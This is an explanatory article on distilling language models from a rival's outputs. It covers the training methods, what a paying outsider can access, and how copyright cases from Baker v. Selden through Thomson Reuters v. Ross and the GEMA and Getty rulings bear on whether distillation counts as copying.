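# What counts as copying a model when its capabilities are distilled from its outputs

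## How one model learns from another's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs, scores or probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers have used the method for more than a decade to make small, cheap models that do most of what a large one can do. It becomes contentious when the teacher and student belong to rival companies. Anyone with a paid account can collect a commercial model's answers and train on them without seeing the file that holds the model. People disagree about what a company that does this has taken. Some think it took only ideas, which copyright law leaves free for everyone. Others think it took a costly secret, or broke a promise it made when it signed up. Still others think a student that behaves like its teacher is a copy, however it was made. Part of this dispute is legal, but much of it depends on what the training does.

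Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. Kim and Rush (2016) extended it to models that write whole sentences in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that labs now routinely distil their own products, and accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission.

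### Weights, outputs and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that runs text through them. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore produces both text, which users see, and the probabilities behind each token, which they usually don't.

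Training sets a model's weights by comparing its predictions with real text and nudging each weight in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process from the weights of a trained model, using a smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers fine-tune a model to answer questions, write in a certain style, or refuse dangerous requests. Most distillation of language models is fine-tuning on examples that another model produced.

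### Four ways to distil

Hinton and colleagues had the student match the teacher's probabilities as well as the right answers. One of their illustrations was an image classifier. For a photo of a BMW, a good classifier puts nearly all its probability on "BMW", but the remainder is informative, because a garbage truck gets many times more of it than a carrot does. The leftovers record what the teacher has learned about which things resemble which. They are also so small that ordinary training would hardly register them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

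$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's score for option $i$. Suppose the scores for BMW, truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0 (invented numbers). At $T=1$ the probabilities come out at 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At $T=5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student has something to learn from. With $q$ for the student's probabilities and $y$ for the correct answer, the student minimises

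$$L=-(1-\alpha)\log q_y(1)\;-\;\alpha\,T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)$$

The first term penalises the student for giving the right answer a low probability, and the second penalises it for differing from the teacher's predictions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and the factor $T^2$ keeps a high temperature from shrinking the second term's influence.

Training on another model's outputs can have a large effect. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single setting for that digit, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the small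 probability of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

Training on the teacher's written answers asks for much less access. Kim and Rush gave a recipe for machine translation: train a teacher, run it over the source sentences, and train the student on the translations that come out. The student minimises the ordinary next-token loss,

$$L=-\sum_n \log q(y_n \mid x,\,y_{<n})$$

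where $x$ is the prompt, $y_n$ is the $n$-th token of the teacher's answer and $y_{<n}$ is everything before it. This is the loss a developer would use on human-written text, with the teacher's text in its place. Kim and Rush kept just one translation per sentence, which in their German–English experiment accounted for about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, a student with half the layers, each half as wide, roughly matched the teacher and ran ten times faster.

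Sampled text carries less information than the teacher's probabilities, but with enough samples, training on text approaches the same result. If a teacher continues a sentence with "set" 80% of the time and "dictionary" 20% of the time, a hundred sampled answers will contain about eighty "set"s and twenty "dictionary"s, and training on them moves the student towards the same proportions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical guide from an AI company, states formally that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. A student trained only on text does lose information about rare outputs. In the digit experiments, much of the useful information was in the ratios between probabilities like one in a million and one in a billion, which are too small to estimate from any practical number of samples.

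Many recent models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. As the software developer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026, traces are ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad, so a student can learn from them through the same next-token loss, with the trace placed before the answer. Traces teach more than answers do. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher quoted in eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026), compared the difference to learning mathematics from a book that works through every step instead of one that prints only the solutions. A trace may not describe what the teacher's weights computed, but a student can still learn from it as long as the steps lead to right answers. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight model on 400,000 prompts with reasoning and answers from a larger model, and the trained model scored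 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

These methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote, but once deployed, the student has to continue text that it wrote itself. An early mistake leads it into text unlike any it saw from the teacher, and the errors compound. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess beginner who watches a grandmaster's games and sees superb moves in positions the beginner will never reach. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

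On-policy distillation turns the arrangement round, so that the student writes and the teacher grades. For each token of the student's attempt, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given that token. A common version minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ stray from the teacher's $p$ on text the student wrote:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\sum_n\Big[\log q(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})-\log p(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\Big]$$

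Reverse KL heavily penalizes a token when the student gave it a high probability and the teacher gave it a low one. This lets a small student concentrate on the outputs the teacher makes most likely. Forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task. Thinking Machines gives an example of the penalties on a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The words that began each mistaken line of reasoning were penalized heavily, but the final wrong answer was barely penalized because it followed predictably from what came before.

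On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. In figures from the Qwen3 developers, quoted by Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% on AIME'24 with 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% with 1,800 hours. The method is also harder to describe as copying outputs, because the student may train on no sentence that the teacher wrote. Tang and Yen (2026) used it alongside ordinary distillation in *Imprinting*, where two students generated their own answers to about 7,000 questions and the teacher supplied only scores.

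### What a paying outsider can do

A company can use all four methods on its own models or on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival with a paid account for a closed model can use only some of them.

A paid account provides written answers, so anyone with one can use the second method unless the provider detects them and cuts them off. Token probabilities are mostly unavailable. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for them whenever the model reasons before answering, and developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the same request as "ignored".

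Reasoning traces fall in between. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the reasoning tokens but can see only a summary of them. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw trace, that a separate model writes the summary, and that several recent Claude models may refuse if asked to spell out their reasoning in the answer. It is unclear how well these barriers work. Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in July, in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full reasoning chains or token probabilities. Anthropic has since tightened its interface against what it describes, in *Preserved thinking*, as a common technique for extracting the reasoning it encrypts.

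An outsider also can't grade in the strict sense, because the reverse KL needs the teacher's probability for each token of text the teacher didn't write. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) also assumes that both models cut text into the same tokens, which rival companies' models often don't, though Tang and Yen used an estimate that works across different vocabularies. The outsider can instead ask for a mark in words. The student drafts an answer, the rival's model scores it against a list of criteria, and the score serves as a reward. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way. The student learns far less from one mark per answer than from a score on every token, but the teacher's judgement still shapes what it learns.

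So an outsider can realistically use only a model's written answers, summaries of its reasoning, and the marks it gives. Sokhansanj notes that "distillation" originally often meant matching probabilities and has since widened to include these looser methods. Much of the distillation that companies now fight over differs from the procedure Hinton and colleagues described.

### How this differs from stealing the weights

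A thief who breaks into a company's servers and downloads a model's weights has an exact copy of the model. The copy needs no training and gives the same probabilities as the original on every prompt. If the thief doesn't change the file, comparing it with the original shows that it is a copy.

No such comparison is possible for a student, because it usually starts from its own weights and may have fewer of them in a different arrangement. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks separately, averaged their predictions, and distilled the average into one network of the usual size. A single network trained the ordinary way classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the student 60.8%. The student recovered most of the gain from averaging, even though there was no single set of weights for it to duplicate.

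Sokhansanj writes that the model remains a black box to a distiller. A third practice, model extraction, is similar to distillation. Law professor Camilla Hrdy, writing for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, describes extraction as systematic querying that aims to reproduce a model's entire functionality and uncover its architecture and weights. Distillation, she writes, usually aims at a smaller model that performs well on particular tasks. She calls the difference subtle and notes that some sources classify distillation as "model stealing" anyway.

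### One answer, four things to take

Suppose a programmer asks a commercial model why a script for matching customer records takes an hour to run. The programmer also wants the project folder tidied and the licence check in a paid software library switched off. The model replies (the example is invented):

Your script looks up each customer in a list, which takes longer as the list grows. Looking them up in a set would take about the same time at any size. To find the slow step, you could time each function on 1,000 records and again on 10,000, then start with the one whose share of the total time grows. The folder also contains old_matches.csv, a 4 GB file the script no longer reads. Do you want me to delete it? I won't switch off the library's licence check, but if your key has expired, the vendor can renew it.

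The first sentence states a fact found in any data structures textbook, so a student model that learns it from this answer could have learned it elsewhere.

The second example shows a **skill**. Timing functions at two input sizes will find the slow step in scripts that neither model has seen, so the student could learn a method it can reuse. One example is unlikely to teach the method, but thousands might, and reasoning traces would show more of the working than the finished answer does.

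The teacher's question to the user about the file reflects a **behavioural policy**, a model's settled way of choosing what to say or do across situations, as distinct from what it knows or can solve. The teacher could have deleted the file without asking, and an equally knowledgeable model might have. A single question is weak evidence of a policy, which can be seen only in how a model acts over many cases.

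The refusal at the end comes from **safety training**, which developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. This label overlaps with the previous one, since a developer may well have trained the model to ask before deleting things to prevent harm too. But a refusal is easy to spot in the collected answers, and a distiller who doesn't want it can delete that sentence before training.

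The next-token loss sums over every token in the teacher's reply, so it trains the student to imitate the whole reply without distinguishing between its parts. If the teacher instead graded the student's own drafts, the training material would be different. A draft might delete a file without asking, and the teacher's low probability for that step would push the student towards asking first.

Hinton and colleagues observed that people tend to identify what a network knows with the values of its weights, and suggested thinking of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A distiller has taken none of the model if the model is its weights, but if it is the mapping, the distiller has taken whatever part the student reproduces. That part could be the fact about lists and sets, the method for finding slow code, the habit of asking first, the refusal, or some mixture, and it remains unclear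 which of these, if any, is "the model".

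## The view that distillation takes only ideas

Several legal writers have concluded that a company can't use copyright to stop a rival from distilling its model. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, finds infringement unlikely under existing US law but argues that the law needs rethinking. Sokhansanj goes further, writing that copyright "can be ruled out". *AI distillation and the law*, an article in Monash Lens, gives the core argument, which is that a student model copies behaviour, and copyright doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods of operation. Case law strongly supports this argument, although it is stronger for the student model than for the text that the distiller collects to train it.

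### Explaining a method and using it

The main precedent is *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a US Supreme Court case about account books. In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book explaining a system of book-keeping that fitted the entries for a day, a week or a month onto one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books ruled on much the same plan, with the columns arranged differently. The court ruled for Baker, holding that Selden's copyright stopped others from reprinting his explanation but not from using his system. It gave the example of someone who discovers a medicine and publishes a book about it. The author can stop others from printing the book, but needs a patent to stop them from making the medicine, and the Patent Office grants a patent only after examining whether the invention is new.

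Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts, ideas, methods or systems in the work. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act now excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the work describes it. On this view, a student model that learns from a rival's answers how to debug a script is in the same position as Baker's customers, who used a method that somebody else's text explained.

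Sometimes an idea is hard to separate from its expression. Nobody could use Selden's system without ruling lines and writing headings much like the ones in his book, so the court let others use those too. The doctrine of merger grew from this reasoning. It leaves expression unprotected when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because owning the expression would then mean owning the idea.

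In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that the effort and expense of collecting facts don't earn copyright protection. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its white pages to Feist, which was compiling a directory for a larger area and used the listings anyway. Of the 46,878 entries in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. This proved the copying, but Rural still lost, because a copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied something original, meaning something the author created independently and with at least a little creativity. Names and telephone numbers are facts, and listing them alphabetically takes no creativity. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had rewarded the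 labour of collecting facts. By the same reasoning, the cost of building a teacher model, which AI companies often point to, earns no extra protection for the facts in its answers.

### Software rebuilt from its behaviour

US copyright law treats programs as literary works. Someone who rewords a novel but keeps its plot and characters can still infringe, so a rival could infringe by copying a program's detailed structure, even after rewriting every line. It is hard to tell how much of that structure is idea. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set out a method for deciding this in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), and several other appeals courts have adopted it.

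When the programmer Claude Arney left Computer Associates for Altai, he took the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let one program run on several operating systems. He used it to write Altai's version, OSCAR, and about 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked Arney's copy away and had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts from a description of what those parts had to do. Altai accepted liability for the first version and an award of $364,444. The court held that the rewritten version didn't infringe.

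The method has three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court takes the older program apart into levels, from the individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level it removes ideas, anything that efficiency dictates (an application of merger), anything that outside constraints such as hardware or industry practice dictate, and anything in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** It compares whatever remains with the accused program, and considers how important any copied part is to the older program as a whole.

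A later dispute came closer to distillation, because a company built a rival program by studying how the original behaved. SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write scripts for it in a language SAS developed. World Programming wanted to sell a program that could run those scripts, so it built one to give the same outputs as SAS's for the same inputs, with minor exceptions. Without access to SAS's source code, it bought copies of a "Learning Edition" of the SAS program, studied how they behaved, and wrote its own program.

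SAS sued in England, and the English court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice. One concerned a practice much like distillation, in which a developer runs the same test scripts through both programs and compares the outputs while writing the second. In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the Court ruled that a program's functionality is not a form of expression, because protecting it would let companies "monopolise ideas". It also ruled that a lawful licensee who only observes, studies and tests a program to reproduce its functions doesn't infringe the copyright in it.

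That ruling fits distillation imperfectly. It concerns someone who obtained a licensed copy of a program, whereas a chatbot's customer sends questions to a program that stays on the provider's servers. The CJEU also treated SAS's user manual differently from its software. Single commands and keywords in the manual were not protected, but the author's choice, sequence and combination of words could be, and reproducing them could infringe copyright. A chatbot's answers are text, so they are more like the manual than like the functions World Programming rebuilt.

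SAS also lost a later suit in Texas, which claimed that World Programming had copied its program's "input formats" and "output designs" but didn't allege that it had copied any code. World Programming produced evidence that an earlier version of the SAS system was in the public domain, that the language was free for anyone to use, and that much of the rest consisted of facts, mathematics and ordinary tables and graphs. The trial judge asked SAS to identify what was left to protect. SAS kept replying that its work was creative, and the judge dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit, another US appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023).

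This is weaker support for distillers than the European ruling, because SAS lost for lack of evidence. An owner who did the filtering properly might do better. Judge Newman dissented, calling the decision a "far-reaching change", as Crouch (2023) reports in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the Supreme Court decided the dispute between Google and Oracle on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying, and left open whether software interfaces can have copyright at all.

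World Programming won on copyright but was still held liable in a separate American case. A jury found that it had obtained its licence by fraud and had engaged in unfair practices, and the court tripled the damages, bringing the award to $79 million. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, similarly argues that the legal stakes of distillation lie in how the distiller got access to the teacher and what contracts or statutes govern that access.

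### The Altai test on one answer

Suppose the provider of the programming assistant sues over the invented answer about the slow script. Assume for now that copyright protects the answer and that the provider owns the copyright. The Second Circuit designed its test for the structure of programs, so it applies to a short piece of prose only by analogy.

The answer has roughly four levels of abstraction. The lowest is its 100 words in order. The second is the sequence of points, from the cause of the delay to the unused file and then the licence check. The third is what those points convey: a fact about lists and sets, a way of finding slow code, a habit of asking before deleting, and a refusal. The highest is the purpose of helping someone with a slow script and an untidy folder.

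Filtration removes most of this.

| Part of the answer | Reason to remove it | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a list slows down as it grows; searching a set doesn't | Fact | The wording of two sentences |
| Time each function at two input sizes | Method | The wording, and perhaps the choice of 1,000 and 10,000 |
| The unused 4 GB file | Fact about the user's own folder | Very little |
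| The question about deleting it | Merger, since there are few ways to ask | Nothing |
| Declining to switch off the licence check and suggesting a renewal | Rule of conduct, which is an idea | The wording of one sentence |
| The order of the points | Outside constraint, since it follows the user's requests | Nothing |

Only some plain wording remains. To finish the test, a court would compare that wording with something the distiller made, and the result would depend on what it chose to compare. It might look first at the student model. Given a slow script for matching invoices, the student might recommend a set and ask before deleting an old file. It would be using the fact about sets and following the habit of asking first, but in its own sentences, so the court would find nothing protected in its answer. If the student repeated the teacher's sentence about timing functions word for word,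 the idea-expression distinction would be no defence.

A provider could argue instead that the student's weights are themselves a copy of the teacher, or a work derived from it. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, a law firm's analysis, Hulse, Newby and colleagues expect that argument to struggle because the student may have a different architecture, and because a model consists mostly of numbers, while copyright protects expression. In this respect the student is like the rewritten OSCAR, which did the original's job without containing its code.

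The distiller's training file holds the teacher's answers word for word, just as the first OSCAR held Arney's copied code. Ordinary distillation from written answers therefore copies a great deal of text, although Monash Lens says that distillation "copies behaviour, not text". The article also relies on *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which courts allowed reverse engineering of game consoles. The defendants in both cases had copied code to study it, and they won because the courts held that copying to be fair use. Those cases suggest that a distiller could have a defence for the file, but they don't show that the file contains nothing protected. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a legal publisher sued a rival that had trained on its summaries of cases, concerned how far fair use covers training on a competitor's text. A distiller who has the teacher grade the student's own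 drafts may avoid the problem, because there may be no file of the teacher's prose.

### A hundred thousand answers

Distillers collect answers in bulk. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Feist* that a hundred uncopyrightable facts "do not magically change their status" when someone gathers them together, and the same is true of a hundred thousand. But a collection can be protected if its author selected or arranged the contents with some originality. This thin protection covers only the selection and arrangement, so anyone can reuse the facts.

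The distiller chooses what goes into a distillation set by writing the prompts and discarding the poor answers. The provider's model answers requests one at a time, and the provider never assembles the collection. Any copyright in the selection would therefore belong to the distiller, the company accused of copying. The order of the examples is an even weaker basis for a claim, since developers usually shuffle them before training.

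The provider has a better argument, based on the months its staff spent deciding what the model should put in an answer, such as a cause before a cure, or an alternative alongside a refusal. These decisions barely show in one answer but would be plain across 100,000. However, such a consistent pattern looks like a rule for producing answers, and section 102(b) excludes procedures and systems from copyright protection. The Federal Circuit rejected a related argument from SAS, about the overall selection and arrangement of its inputs and outputs, because SAS offered no evidence for it. An AI company with complete logs could offer plenty of evidence, but stronger proof that its model always follows the pattern would also make the pattern look more like a system.

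The result would be different if the provider's staff had selected 100,000 answers and published them as a teaching set. A rival that copied the same selection could infringe the thin copyright in it, even though anyone could still use the methods in the answers.

The size of the file does matter to whether the distiller copied the teacher's wording. At 100 words an answer, the file contains ten million words of the teacher's prose. Filtration would remove some of those words but not all, and a court might find it hard to dismiss the rest as trivial. The distiller's position then depends on whether anyone holds copyright in that prose.

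### Who owns a model's answers

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office's report of 29 January 2025, as Hulse and colleagues summarise it, found that writing a prompt generally isn't enough human contribution. The Office's opinion doesn't bind courts in infringement cases, but most courts that have considered the matter have reached similar conclusions. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which Monash Lens cites, the court confirmed the human-author requirement after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named a machine as the sole author of an image. Guan concludes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that this requirement puts most model outputs outside copyright.

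The rule is a serious obstacle for the provider, because it applies to the wording that survived filtration. Nobody at the company wrote or saw the sentence about timing functions. Sokhansanj also argues on policy grounds that copyright in outputs would let AI companies control what others do with text the companies didn't write.

There are exceptions, but they help the provider only a little. An answer may quote code that the user wrote. It may contain a stock warning written by the provider's staff, who are human authors, although a short warning may have little originality. The teacher may also reproduce a page of a novel it memorised, in which case the novelist might have a claim against the distiller.

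Even where an output does have copyright, the provider may have assigned it to the customer. AI companies' terms commonly transfer whatever rights the company has in the output, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used terms of this kind. A company that has transferred its rights can't easily prove ownership, which is the first thing a plaintiff must show. But if the terms make the transfer conditional on the customer keeping to the rest of the contract, a distiller who broke the contract may never have received the rights. And where a distiller works through resellers or accounts in other people's names, the rights may have gone to the account holder. In either case, the provider has no copyright if no human wrote the text.

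British law is less of an obstacle to the provider. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects a literary work that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it as the author. Protection lasts until 50 years after the end of the year in which the work was made. For a chatbot's answer, the author could be the provider, which built and ran the model, or the customer, who asked for the text. It is also uncertain whether such text can meet the requirement of originality, which courts now define by an author's own intellectual choices. The government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the protection. While it lasts, a provider suing over a training file in Britain would have an argument unavailable in the United States, but it would still have to deal with its own terms and show that the protected part was more than facts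 and methods.

### Text that nobody reads

The idea-expression distinction assumes a reader who can separate a work's ideas from its wording. Under *Baker*, the purpose of publishing a book on a useful art is to pass on the knowledge in it, and a reader can use that knowledge to keep accounts after forgetting the sentences. A student model trains on the method and the wording together, although it may later use the method in new words.

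Another passage in *Baker* is awkward for distillers. The court said that people were free to practise the art Selden described, but that reusing his way of stating it in another book meant to teach it would infringe. A distillation file likewise exists only to teach. A distiller can answer that the file isn't a book, that nobody will read it, and that the trained student model practises the art as Baker's customers did.

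The distinction between ideas and expression also doesn't cover traits that a reader can't see in the text. A student model can pick up some traits from data whose meaning has nothing to do with them, and these traits are neither ideas that the text conveys nor part of how it expresses ideas.

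## What courts have said about training on a rival's text

In September 2026, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* became the first case in which a US appeals court ruled on whether training an AI system on copyrighted text can be fair use. It is the closest decided case to a dispute over distillation because Ross had trained its system on a competitor's text. The system never showed that text to its users. Ross lost, though it should have won if training takes only ideas.

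### A search engine trained on Westlaw's summaries

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, prints headnotes above the court opinions it publishes. Each headnote summarises one point of law and links to the passage that supports it. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how three computer science students from Toronto set out to compete with Westlaw. Their company, Ross Intelligence, built a search engine that took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from court opinions. Ross priced it in line with Westlaw and compared the two in advertisements, and some law firms switched to Ross.

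Ross had about ten million US court opinions, which anyone may copy, but it needed examples of which passages answered which questions. It hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo asked a legal question and listed four to six passages, each marked great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took their questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes because this was easy, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

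The memos therefore used both the wording of Westlaw's editors and their judgement about which passage supports which point. That judgement is much like what a distiller collects from a teacher model, since both pair questions with good answers. The court, however, based its infringement ruling on the wording of the headnotes.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions they summarised. Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the District of Delaware, reviewed them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. In February 2025, he held that Ross had infringed the copyright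 in those headnotes and that its use of them was not fair.

Ross appealed. Its lawyer told the Third Circuit at a hearing in June 2026 that Bibas's ruling called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". The appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September, and Montgomery-Reeves wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

### Originality and merger

Thomson Reuters tells its headnote editors to describe the law accurately, keep to 800 characters where possible, and generally follow the court's own language. The appeals court still found a "creative spark" in the headnotes. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that an editor had to decide which points of law mattered and how to put them, which was enough to meet copyright's low standard of originality. Bibas had gone further and suggested that even a headnote quoting a judge word for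 word could be original, because the editor chose what to cut, much as a sculptor does with marble. The appeals court left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim quotation.

Ross and its supporters also relied on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect expression when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) argued that merger rules out copyright in any individual headnote. Bibas had rejected this defence because there are many ways to state a point of law, and the appeals court left his judgment standing. The headnotes give his view some support, because each differed significantly from the opinion it summarised, so the judge who wrote the opinion had already put the point another way.

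The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, disagreed strongly. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen wrote that the court had got merger wrong and had done "a disservice to fair use". The complaint about merger has some force. Even when a legal rule can be worded in more than one way, there may be only a few ways to state it briefly and accurately. If the rule is that a tenant must give 30 days' notice, a competitor can do little more than rearrange the sentence.

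The ruling suggests that the filtration stage of the *Altai* test would remove less text in a distillation case. If a one-sentence legal summary can keep its copyright despite strict drafting guidelines, the programming assistant's sentence about timing functions might too, had a person written it.

### Competing purpose

US courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that judges at the June hearing spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw.

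Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and showed its customers only public judicial opinions. According to Brinsa, the court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", meaning that it gave the headnotes little or no new purpose or character.

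Ross also cited the software cases that distillers tend to rely on, including *Sega v. Accolade*. The court distinguished them because those defendants had needed to copy code to reach its unprotected functions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had, but it used headnotes because they were faster.

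Most of the other considerations also counted against Ross, although the headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured it. The court treated each headnote as a complete work, even though Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Market harm counted against Ross because it was trying to replace Westlaw.

When Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, it argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose of the copying. Connectix and Sony both sold a way to play PlayStation games, yet Connectix won, which suggests that a shared purpose doesn't rule out fair use when the copying is necessary. A narrower description might not have helped Ross, though, because Thomson Reuters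 had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function.

The court refused the rehearing on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that Ross will ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and that Ross's lawyer thinks the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability.

### Applying the ruling to a distiller

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on 100,000 answers from a rival's chatbot. The company's purpose would be at least as close to its rival's as Ross's was to Westlaw's, since both would be selling a general assistant. It couldn't defend itself just by showing that its chatbot never repeats the rival's sentences, because the court ruled against Ross even though Ross's search engine never displayed a headnote. A distiller with no competing product, such as a hospital that trains a small model to sort its own messages, would have a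 better case.

Whether the distiller needed to copy is harder to judge. It could argue that a closed model's outputs are the only way to study what the model does, just as Accolade could study the code only by disassembling it. That argument might work for a researcher studying how the teacher behaves. But a developer who wants a model that can debug code could hire programmers, start from an open-weight model, or use reinforcement learning. A court might conclude that the developer used the rival's answers because they were cheaper.

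Some distillers also resemble Ross in how they got access. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the court says that Ross tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and that an employee posed as a solo practitioner to ask about an account. The court said that, to whatever extent good faith matters in fair use, it counted against Ross. A distiller that uses accounts under false names would face the same argument. The ruling is less useful for deciding whether a company is responsible for answers it buys from a data supplier, because Ross didn't contest on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying.

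The biggest difference between the two situations is authorship. Human editors wrote Westlaw's text, but most model outputs have no human author, so in the United States a provider's copyright claim would usually fail before the court reached fair use.

Ross's system also wasn't generative, meaning it returned existing passages and wrote nothing of its own. The court stressed this, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes a similar view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). A distilled student model writes new text, which makes its training easier to call transformative, but it can also recite text it trained on, which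 could hurt the distiller's case.

### Whether weights contain a copy

*Ross* concerned copying text into training memos. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy, and they reached different conclusions.

GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT could recite song lyrics in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Regional Court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court thought it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works in detail, and irrelevant that the model stores probabilities instead of plain text. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court treated both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers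 as reproductions. It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers preparing training data but not the training itself.

Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope by treating incidental memorisation as copying. The appeal was still pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court in July 2026.

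The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained partly on Getty Images' photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that bringing the finished model into the country counted as importing an "infringing copy". The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the High Court rejected this argument on 4 November, holding that the weights don't contain or reproduce the photographs. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point in December 2025.

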